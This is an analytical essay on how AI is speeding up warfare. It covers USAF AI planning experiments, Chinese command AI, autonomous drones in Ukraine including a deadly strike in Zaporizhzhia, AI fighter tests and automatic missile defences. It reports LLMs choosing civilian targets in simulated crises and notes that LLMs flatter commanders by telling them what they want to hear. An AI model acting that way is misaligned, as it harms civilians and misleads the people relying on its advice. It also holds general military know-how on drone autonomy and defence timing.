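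Language models have broken legal limits in simulations. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choosing the actions. All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, nearly four times Gemini 2.5's average of 0.90. These were off-the-shelf models, not adapted for military use, and all are now old. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but they are a good reason not to rely on the model alone to keep plans within legal limits. A separate program could delete every plan that hits a listed hospital, though it would miss plans that hit unlisted ones.

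Developers can combine language models with optimisers. The language model turns the commander's written instructions into values and constraints, the optimiser searches for the best plan, and the language model explains the result. The language model no longer has to do the arithmetic, but it may still mistranslate the instructions, in which case the optimiser solves the wrong problem.

### DASH 2: ten plans in eight seconds

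The Air Force tests planning tools in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Air battle managers, who direct aircraft during a mission, first work through a scenario with their usual tools to set a baseline. Software teams watch them and then spend two weeks writing a tool for one narrow decision, testing it on similar scenarios as they go. The experiments therefore test the tools on problems much like the ones their developers have studied.

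The task in DASH 2, in 2025, was to match weapons to targets. A general on the programme told reporters that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software was about 400 times faster. That figure compares the time per plan, which was 5.3 minutes for staff and 0.8 seconds for the AI tools. An officer waiting for a set of options would care more about the total wait, which fell by a factor of 120.

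*How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes a much lower figure from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team that leads DASH. He said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. The Air Force has not explained the gap. Ohlund's figure may include the time people spent using the tools, since the final demonstrations compared people working alone with people working with software. In that case, a 16-minute task would take one minute, and the software would account for only a few seconds of it.

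Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading them all in that hour would leave an officer about 0.6 seconds for each, so in practice the officer reads the top few and trusts the ranking for the rest. The Air Force hasn't said which tools were optimisers and which used language models, but output on this scale looks more like the work of a search program than of a language model writing out each plan.

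Some of the plans would not have worked. The general described the errors as subtle, like failing to pick the right sensor for the weather. Henley still rates the software as accurate as people, which is possible if the people's plans also contained errors, as DASH 3 later suggested. Henley says that in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

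If 70 percent of the plans are good, someone still has to find the three bad ones in every ten. If an officer needs a minute to check each plan, checking ten takes ten minutes, and the software goes from being 120 times as fast as the 16 minutes of human planning to less than twice as fast. An officer who needs only one good plan can stop at the first that passes, after about a minute and a half on average. The time saved therefore depends mostly on how long each check takes and how many plans the commander wants to compare.

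### DASH 3: 97 percent against 48

For DASH 3, in September 2025, six companies and the Air Force squadron that hosts the series built tools to produce complete courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an air strike or finding somewhere for aircraft to land after an attack on their base, to odd ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was drifting.

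According to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took around 19 minutes to produce options, 48 percent of which were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute and were "up to 90% faster". For the best tool, 97 percent of the options were viable and tactically valid.

Henley's wording leaves it unclear whether the 19 minutes covers one option or all the options for one problem. If it covers one, people spent about 40 minutes per valid plan (19 ÷ 0.48). If it covers three, as the 16 minutes in DASH 2 did, they spent about 13 minutes. The 90 percent reduction doesn't resolve this, because it would leave 1.9 minutes, not "under one minute". The 90 percent must be approximate, use another baseline, or include some human time. The software was clearly much faster at producing a set of options, but the time per plan is too uncertain to quote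 a ratio.

The comparison of quality is also uneven, because the 97 percent is the best tool's result, while the 48 percent appears to describe the human participants in general. Henley doesn't report the tools' average, the best human team's result or the number of plans behind either percentage. The most accurate tool may not have been the fastest.

Ohlund himself supplied most of the caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, set a one-hour limit and kept everyone under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces. One enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. The networks and weapon data participants normally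 use are classified, so they had to work with unclassified approximations.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Many of the people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, but the best software did not. The people's score of 48 percent is therefore probably lower than they would get on an ordinary air strike with their own data. It still has some relevance to war, where staff also face unfamiliar problems and have to remember long briefings when they are tired.

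The 97 percent figure excludes the time people spent preparing the tool's input. The company behind the tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its algorithm could use. If that took an hour, the first plan took an hour and a minute, and only later plans from the same briefing took one minute each. A new briefing would require at least some of this work again.

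The weather was also simpler than in war, because the simulation could not model it properly and the organisers announced its effects themselves, for example by closing an airfield. The organisers saw no hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up, but Ohlund still worried about models that have not learned military jargon and acronyms. He said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's framework for producing an executable plan. One participant rated some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point.

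DASH 3 is better evidence that software speeds up work than that combat has become machine-paced, because the organisers, rather than an enemy, set the one-hour limit. Even so, the 48 percent figure is a warning that people plan worse when hurried, and an enemy who could impose such a limit would benefit.

### The 2026 rounds

In a two-week experiment called MASH in May 2026, the Air Force tried to run several planning functions in sequence: recommending actions, matching weapons and generating full courses of action. Each simulation combined tools from three teams, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

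Errors can accumulate in a chain like this. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 73 percent of the time. At 97 percent each, the figure is 91 percent. The Air Force has published no validity rate for MASH and was still analyzing the data when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop.

The best available figure is a captain's recollection, quoted by Henley, that the team used the tool to complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour it had needed for one a week earlier. This is an anecdote, and the team had also gained a week of practice and had developers sitting behind it, fixing problems. But unlike the 400-fold figure, it describes people doing a whole job with the software.

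At five or six taskings an hour, each took 10 to 12 minutes if the team handled them one at a time. If the tools ran for about a minute, as in DASH 3, people spent most of each tasking reading, choosing and passing on the results. Making the software ten times faster would then save less than a minute per tasking, and further gains would have to come from people checking the results faster or checking them less.

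Another DASH round followed in July. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the organisers changed the rules of engagement while the scenario was running, which tests whether a tool can take in a new constraint without its developers' help. Henley gives no figures for speed or validity.

Ohlund said that this round focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others do. An ordinary optimiser treats the enemy as fixed. In the example above, the plan worth 11.6 points is worth only 6 if the radar's crew drives off before the attack, while sending both aircraft at the launcher is worth 9.2 in either case. Software that accounts for the enemy's reply may therefore choose the second plan. Such software needs much more computation and a reasonable model of what the enemy wants, which is harder to obtain than a table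 of missile ranges.

### The Chinese tool that was "43 percent faster"

In April 2026 several outlets reported that a Chinese military AI had made combat decisions 43 percent faster than human commanders. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) traces the claim to a paper in the journal *Command Control and Simulation*. A team led by Bo Huang of China's National University of Defence Technology published the paper on 12 March.

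The tool seems to do something narrower than planning. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian summary of the South China Morning Post's report, describes a language model that works with live battlefield data and shows a battalion commander which important facts are missing. In a simulated beach landing, enemy armour was moving and nobody had information about the enemy's reserves. Within seconds, the tool flagged the gap and recommended sending reconnaissance units to look for an ambush. In Boyd's terms, it mostly helps with orientation.

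The 43 percent figure appears to compare a command team's speed with the tool to its speed before, rather than a machine's speed to a commander's. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) says that response times fell by almost half, which suggests that the figure is a cut in time, so a 10-minute cycle would shrink to 5.7 minutes. If the team's speed rose by 43 percent instead, the cycle would take 7 minutes. Either gain would be useful, but far smaller than those the Air Force reports for software alone.

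The test also compared the tool with five officers averaging 12 years' service, too few to establish much. The researchers acknowledge that the tool works poorly for a commander with no recorded decisions, and that they have not tested it for fighting in cities or mountains. CW Pakistan writes that the Chinese army has deployed the tool, but says only that it is part of a command platform that can support a battalion, which doesn't show that any battalion relies on it.

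Second-hand accounts of this journal have misled people before. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post, citing another paper in the journal, reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, which makes one of those models, fell 11.5 percent on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) examined the paper and concluded that it contained no military AI and no experiment on Baidu's model.

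China is clearly interested in such tools. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, to learn what it wants from AI for command and targeting. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). However, Nouwens found that Chinese researchers regard AI for command as a distant goal, and listed shortages of talent and trustworthy data among the obstacles.

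China's official position is that human commanders have final authority over AI-enabled operations. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) counted the articles in the army's newspaper that insist on this. The number rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, somewhat faster than the newspaper's coverage of AI as a whole. Lim treats this as evidence of what the army has committed itself to, not of what its officers believe. He also points out that purges have removed the most experienced commanders, which may make relying on the software more tempting.

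### Language models inside American command software

Less is public about the models American headquarters already use than about the experimental tools. Drinkall's survey of contracts shows that Anthropic's Claude has run in a classified cloud since November 2024, through Amazon and Palantir, for work that includes summarising intelligence. xAI, Anthropic and Google won Pentagon contracts in July 2025. In 2025 Drinkall could only infer that Maven used a language model; the reports linking Claude and Grok to the Iran campaign came in 2026.

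Staff most plausibly used the models to search, summarise and rank. None of these sources shows that either model wrote courses of action, and none gives an error rate for either. Which model a headquarters has also depends on whether the supplier will allow the use.

Thunderforge aims more directly at planning. Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft are building it for the American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. It is meant to draft operations plans and orders and then wargame the options automatically, though a person stays in the loop. Plans at that level can occupy a large staff for weeks, so the software could save a lot of staff time, but few of these plans are needed within minutes.

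Recent language models differ from those in Drinkall's simulations mainly because they work through a problem step by step before answering and can act as agents, running other programs, reading the results and trying again. With the right connections, an agent can calculate how much fuel a route needs instead of guessing. It can also write the assignment problem as code, call an optimiser, look up the forecast, test the plan in a simulator and repair whatever fails. Such agents should prevent many of the errors that staff found in DASH 2, and could take over much of the data preparation behind the 97 percent in DASH 3. Ohlund's verdict that no tool was ready dates from before most of this progress. The 2026 rounds show that separate tools can work as a chain, but without validity figures they can't show how much better the plans have become.

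Better reasoning can also take more time. An agent might spend five minutes testing a plan, while another tool answers in eight seconds. That delay matters when the target is a launcher that will leave in 20 minutes, but hardly matters in planning a campaign. The newest models may therefore have the most effect on larger, slower kinds of planning, where people usually still have time to read the result.

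They may not read it critically, because language models tend to tell users what they want to hear. A commander who asks for the best way to attack from the north may get an excellent plan for doing so, without being told that the south is undefended. In June 2026, the Chinese army's newspaper called this tendency a "severe threat" (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*).

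## Drones and aircraft that complete an attack without an operator

In Ukraine, some drones now fly the last few hundred metres of an attack on their own, and Russia has probably used a few types that also choose their targets. Jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, contributed more to this change than any need for faster decisions. The clearest cases of machines acting faster than people come from staged tests in which AI programs flew fighter aircraft and racing drones.

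### How control passes from the pilot to the drone

Developers can automate a drone's navigation, final approach or choice of target without automating the other two.

A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain. This method locates the drone but does not select a target. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, flies parts of its route by itself, but a person mostly steers the final approach, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

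With target lock, a pilot flies the drone until the final approach, when the machine takes over. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a staged test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, in a field outside Kyiv. A pilot flew a small drone and picked out an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. A red flash on the monitor confirmed the lock, and the pilot let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the moving car. The company's system flies the last 500 metres.

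CSIS learned from an earlier demonstration that, after the switch, one program tracks the object from frame to frame and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the object's outline. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. With some systems, the pilot can still make small corrections if the link holds. If the link fails, nobody can call off the attack, even if a bus pulls up beside the target.

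Target lock software doesn't need to recognise what it is following. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, has a basic version that follows moving shapes which stand out from their background. It would follow a tractor as readily as a tank. The Fourth Law's software is trained on combat footage and can tell some kinds of vehicle apart, but the pilot still chooses which one to attack.

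A drone that selects its own target is an autonomous weapon, and its operator describes a type of target rather than choosing a specific one. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on electronic warfare, explained that an operator can show such a drone what a warehouse looks like, then tell it to fly in a certain direction and attack the first one it sees. The operator has then authorized an attack on any building that resembles what the drone was shown, including buildings the operator has never seen.

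### Why jamming mattered more than speed

Ordinary attack drones need a radio link until impact, and they often lose it just before. Many Russian vehicles and positions have portable jammers that cover the surrounding 200 to 300 metres. A pilot who can no longer see or steer will usually miss, even if the drone is undamaged.

Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a Romanian article that draws on reporting by The New York Times, describes an attack on a Russian drone team that had moved into abandoned warehouses near the occupied village of Borysivka, in the Kharkiv region. A Ukrainian pilot attacked twice with ordinary drones, but jamming stopped both. Another pilot then used a Bumblebee, a drone with target lock from a company led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The crew lost contact with the drone on its approach, but it kept going and exploded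 against the building. It is unclear whether it hit any soldiers.

In that account, target lock solved a communications problem, and nobody was short of time to decide. The Russian team stayed in place through two failed attacks, and the crew chose the building before handing over control.

The history of the technology also suggests that it was developed to counter jamming. From about mid-2023, Ukraine developed drones with machine vision to stop losing them when the signal dropped, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. CSIS describes the homing system on Russia's Molniya drone as a practical response to electronic warfare rather than an attempt at full autonomy. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to jamming but keeps the pilot in control throughout. They would have no reason to use the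 cable if they mainly wanted to remove slow human decisions.

Speed played some part. A radio link can delay the picture and the pilot's commands by two or three seconds. A truck doing 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has left. Software on board avoids this delay. But a person reacts to a picture in a fraction of a second, so most of the lag comes from the link, and a faster link would help the pilot almost as much as onboard software would.

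Some Ukrainians put more weight on speed. Danylo Tsvok, who leads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told AP that Ukraine needs to decide faster than the enemy. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, argued to NPR that Russian systems can decide in microseconds while human control takes minutes, hours or even days. Azhnyuk sells technology meant to close that gap, and his comparison mixes two kinds of delay. A headquarters might take hours or days to approve an attack, and target lock does not shorten that approval.

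Even if no one chooses targets faster, target lock shortens attacks indirectly because fewer of them fail. The best available figures come from Ukrainian officers and manufacturers whom CSIS interviewed for its early 2025 Ukrainian study. They put the success rate at about 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation in the final approach and 70 to 80 percent with it. At 15 percent, a unit needs 6.7 drones on average for each hit, and at 75 percent it needs 1.3. If it sends them one at a time and each flight takes 20 minutes, the average wait for a hit falls from 2 hours 13 minutes to 27 minutes.

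These rates are estimates by people who know the work, several of whom sell the product. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which the same pilots attacked the same kinds of target with and without the system. An attack also counts as a success if the drone lands within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a successful attack may damage a tank without destroying it.

The gain from target lock also depends on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand, so target lock would improve their results by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Average pilots gain much more, and learning to use the autonomous functions takes a day at most. Target lock is therefore attractive partly because an army short of good pilots can manage with less experienced ones. I still expect jamming to account for much of the difference in success rates, but the interviews don't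 separate its effect from that of pilot skill.

### Russia's V2U

The V2U, a small attack drone, is the best-documented case of Russia going beyond target lock. It carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a commercial minicomputer that can run image-recognition software. CSIS judges that the V2U is likely a fully autonomous weapon, mostly because those that Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of communication. Those it intercepted in June and July had modems for the mobile phone network, which could have linked them to an operator.

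Without a link, nobody can steer the drone after launch or approve what it attacks. It may select a target itself, or it may only fly to a fixed point and explode there. The evidence that it selects targets comes from how these drones behave and from their recognition software, which Ukrainian analysts have identified as a network trained to pick out vehicles, infrastructure and people.

In the most striking report of V2U behaviour, from May 2025, seven of the drones left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as evidence that the drones chose their targets and made decisions as a group. The report is also the least certain, because V2Us intercepted over the next two months still had modems. Unless the seven in May were a different version, an operator could have seen the vehicles and ordered the attack.

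By 2026 Russia was putting similar technology on its cheapest drones. In July, Beskrestnov said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that some Molniya drones now had no antennas, control channels or satellite navigation, which leaves Ukrainian jammers no signal to disrupt. He said these drones were appearing on all fronts. He also said Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month, but that figure seems to include those without AI, and he gave no separate figure for those with it. CSIS cites about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. The number of autonomous Molniyas could be from dozens to thousands a month.

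### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, and that its onboard software then chose a target there, most likely the propane tanks.

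Kramer's sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orin minicomputers inside the drones. The unencrypted data on the module included images of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

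The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that no pilot was flying the drone, but a drone that flies to preset coordinates needs no antenna either. The terrain images explain how it found its way. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who wrote its study of Ukrainian drones, called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But the module is a general-purpose computer that costs a few hundred dollars and could run either navigation or target lock. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Ukrainian intelligence found the same type of module in a Russian cruise missile that August.

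The code is therefore the only direct evidence that the drone selected its own target. If it lists propane tanks as something to recognise and attack, the drone is unlikely to have been simply flying to preset coordinates. But the public has only the Ukrainian officials' description of the code. The officials showed reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules inside were Jetson Orins. Neither the wreckage nor Nvidia's confirmation verified the code, and the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

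The drone's training and other attacks suggest that it was aiming for the propane tanks, but the crash can't confirm this because the drone failed to get around a building near the station and never reached a target. The deaths resulted from a flying error, which a human pilot can also make, and not, as far as anyone knows, from the software mistaking people for something else.

Whether this was an autonomous weapon depends partly on what counts as the target. People chose the petrol station, and the software apparently chose an object within it. A missile that homes in on the hottest part of a ship also picks its own point of impact, but few people would say it selected the ship. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to have had somewhat more autonomy than that, since it was searching for a type of object and could presumably have attacked any tank it found there. It had much less autonomy than a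 drone sent to search a district for anything resembling a military truck.

I think the drone probably selected its own point of attack, given the code and the similar drones recovered before and after. But the attack is a weak example of machine-paced combat, because a petrol station doesn't move and the people who picked it could have taken a week. Russia left the last choice to the drone because an operator can't direct a drone without a link, and perhaps because the attack was a test. Kramer reports that local air-defence officers believe Russia has been testing such drones on petrol stations and military recruitment centres, for reasons that remain unclear.

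### Who chooses most targets

People still seem to choose most of the targets that drones attack in Ukraine. Meduza reports that until the summer of 2026, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only for the final approach, after an operator had picked the target. BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes Ukrainian troops using drones the same way, with the drones locking on and flying the last few hundred metres alone. The head of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR that humans select the targets for the company's drones, which dozens of Ukrainian units use.

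Most drones had even less autonomy than that when Ukraine began buying the technology. In 2024, about 0.5 percent of the drones it ordered had AI (10,000 out of nearly 2 million). The share has certainly grown since, and by 2026 Russia was fitting basic target lock to every version of the Molniya it mass-produced. Neither country publishes figures on how many attacks had targets selected by a person and how many by software, so "most" is a judgement based on the kinds of drone in use.

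Ukraine's official position is less clear than its companies suggest. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the Defence Ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stage of an interception, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until the summer of 2026, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Either the rules don't cover tests or the armed forces interpret them loosely.

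Beskrestnov thinks Russia is ahead because it scaled up faster, although Ukraine started using AI to search for targets earlier and has prototypes of drones that attack by themselves. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will lead armies to remove humans from targeting completely. Jamming alone gives them less reason to do so, because target lock already gets a drone through the last few hundred metres. Armies have reason to let a drone choose its target mainly when jamming or distance breaks the link before anyone can see the target. This is normal in long-range attacks, and Beskrestnov expects software to start identifying targets for Russia's long-range Shahed drones next.

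### Fighter aircraft and racing drones

It is hard to tell from combat in Ukraine whether machines are faster than people, because many other factors vary. Staged contests allow a better comparison, although their organisers control the conditions.

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, built by a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot five rounds to none in guns-only combat. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position at every moment, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from its sensors. The program also relied on head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The score therefore exaggerates the advantage an AI would have had in the air.

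DARPA and the Air Force next put AI programs in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that first flew under AI control in December 2022. In September 2023 it fought mock dogfights over California against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft passed within 2,000 feet of each other, nose to nose, at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout but, according to DARPA, did not have to take over during the dogfights. The flights are good evidence that an AI can manoeuvre safely at close range, but DARPA didn't announce who won, so they don't show whether it fights better than a person.

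Most modern air combat takes place at much longer range, with missiles, which gives people more time. In May and June 2025 the German company Helsing flew its Centaur program in a Swedish Gripen E fighter. In three flights, the last against another real Gripen, the AI manoeuvred the aircraft for long-range engagements and signalled when to fire, but the pilot decided whether to shoot. In December 2025 an uncrewed Boeing MQ-28, teamed with crewed aircraft, destroyed a target drone over Australia with an air-to-air missile. By February 2026 the US Air Force was flying prototypes of its own uncrewed fighters with similar software. All these flights were tests, and none required a person to authorise a shot without time to think.

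Drone racing gives a cleaner measurement of speed. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) describes races between an autonomous drone called Swift and three human champions, held on an indoor course in Switzerland in June 2022. Pilots and software flew the same type of drone through seven gates, and the pilots had a week to practise. Swift used only its onboard camera and motion sensors. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, half a second faster than the best human time.

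Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what its sensors detected into a command, while expert pilots take about 220. A drone flying at 80 kilometres an hour covers 4 metres in the time between the two. Swift still lost 10 races. A pilot who knows the course can start a turn before seeing the gate, which makes up for much of the slower reaction. Pilots also recovered better from mistakes, since Swift had not been trained to continue after a collision.

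In April 2025, an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions of the Drone Racing League in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi. It used a single forward-facing camera and reached nearly 96 kilometres an hour. When the competition returned in January 2026, the human racer MinChan Kim narrowly beat the best autonomous drone.

A drone race is much like the last 500 metres of an attack, when the target has been chosen and the drone only has to reach it. Software flies this part at least as well as the best pilots, and far better than the average soldier with a day's training. But the gates in a race are set in advance, whereas an attacker has to work out whether the vehicle ahead is a missile launcher or a fuel tanker. Fast reactions shorten this identification step only if the software recognises targets well enough for someone to trust it.

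### Swarms under one operator

In a swarm, drones share information and adjust to one another, so one person can direct the group without flying each drone. Flying many drones at once does not make them a swarm. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. CSIS notes that people steered all of them remotely, so the attack took soldiers out of danger without reducing the number of operators. At that time Ukraine had run small experiments with swarms but had not fielded any.

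Since 2021, the Russian company Kronshtadt, which makes large drones, has advertised an uncrewed aircraft that would manage up to ten small ones in flight. The aircraft was still in development in 2024, and CSIS found no sign in public sources or in conversations with Ukrainian soldiers that Russia had used this kind of swarm in combat.

V2U drones may coordinate with one another in flight. They fly in formation in groups of six or seven, and when air defences shoot one down, the others reportedly scatter and regroup. Markings painted on their wings might let their cameras tell one drone from another without a radio signal, though CSIS acknowledges that this is an inference from images. Drones that follow the same route on the same schedule could also look coordinated.

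Combat use by Ukraine has been modest. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones, one to observe and two to drop bombs. People chose the target area, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes among themselves.

The large numbers of drones per operator come from demonstrations. In November 2021, at Fort Campbell in Kentucky, one operator in a DARPA experiment directed 130 real drones and ground robots and 30 simulated ones. Researchers from Oregon State University measured operators' workload during these exercises and found that it passed the overload threshold only about 3 percent of the time. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported a test in which one soldier supervised more than 200 drones. Neither exercise had an enemy jamming the link, shooting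 back and hiding among civilians.

One person can direct so many machines because most of them need no input most of the time. They would need more if the operator had to choose their targets. If each of 100 drones found one possible target every ten minutes, the operator would have six seconds to judge each one. With three drones, as in Ukraine, the operator would have more than three minutes.

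## Air and missile defences that must fire before a person can decide

Machine-paced combat has existed for decades in one field, the defence of ships and bases against incoming missiles. Since about 1980 American warships have carried guns that can detect a missile and shoot it down without human input. Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence system, first fired automatically at ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, though the short time for deciding was only part of the reason.

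### How long a person has

Some anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the water, where the curve of the earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. A radar 15 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres only once it is within about 25 kilometres. A more powerful radar on the same mast would not detect it any sooner, but a radar on an aircraft would.

The time until impact is that range divided by the closing speed. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly slower than sound, arrives after 83 seconds, and one flying at 1,000 metres per second arrives after 25 seconds.

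The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. The radar needs a few seconds to confirm that the object is real, and the interceptor has to hit it far enough away that the wreckage misses the ship. The time left for a decision is

t = (R − d)/v − d/u − s

where R is the detection range, v is the missile's speed, d is the distance from the ship at which the interceptor must hit, u is the interceptor's average speed, and s is the time the radar and launcher need. Suppose the interceptor must hit 5 kilometres out and averages 800 metres per second, and the radar and launcher need 10 seconds. The crew then has about 50 seconds to decide on the slower missile and less than 4 on the faster one. The faster missile has 3.3 times the speed, but it cuts the decision time by a factor of 13, because the ship's own equipment takes as long as before.

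Fifty seconds may be enough for an alert officer to check one missile, and extra officers could help if several arrive together. But four seconds is too short to check the 1,000-metre-per-second missile, however many officers there are.

Ballistic missiles give defenders somewhat more time. A presentation on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives total flight times of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four for its Al Samoud. A Patriot crew has only part of that time, since its radar has to find the missile first.

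### What a supervisor can do in each mode

The Phalanx gun, which dates from the late 1970s, is a ship's last defence against missiles that have got past its other defences. In manual mode, its computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer also fires and judges whether it has destroyed the target. If the gun can hit only targets within about 1,500 metres, it has five seconds to hit a missile approaching at 300 metres per second. A supervisor's most useful decision is therefore when to switch the gun to automatic.

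Some American ships also have software that combines reports from several sensors. According to *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a naval training text, the software either recommends an engagement or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons, jams the incoming missile and launches decoys by itself.

Aegis, which controls the longer-range missiles on cruisers and destroyers, gives officers finer control. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated from detection to kill, with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Officers enter "doctrine statements", rules that trigger automatic actions against targets that meet set conditions. A rule might cover anything flying towards the ship below 50 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. An officer may have an hour to think about such a rule before entering it, even if the missile that later triggers it would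 leave four seconds to respond.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which nothing fires until an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. In both, the operator can abort a missile in flight. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles, as the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. Safeguard was meant to operate at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when few friendly aircraft would be in the way, whereas Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and returning bombers.

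Hawley took part in early studies that found Patriot's automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft because its rules handled ambiguous cases badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. Upgrades then gave Patriot a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step. Crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991, and Hawley says the apparent success made the Army complacent. His main technical complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can influence an engagement.

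### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The software's criteria, which covered such missiles from all over the world, were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.

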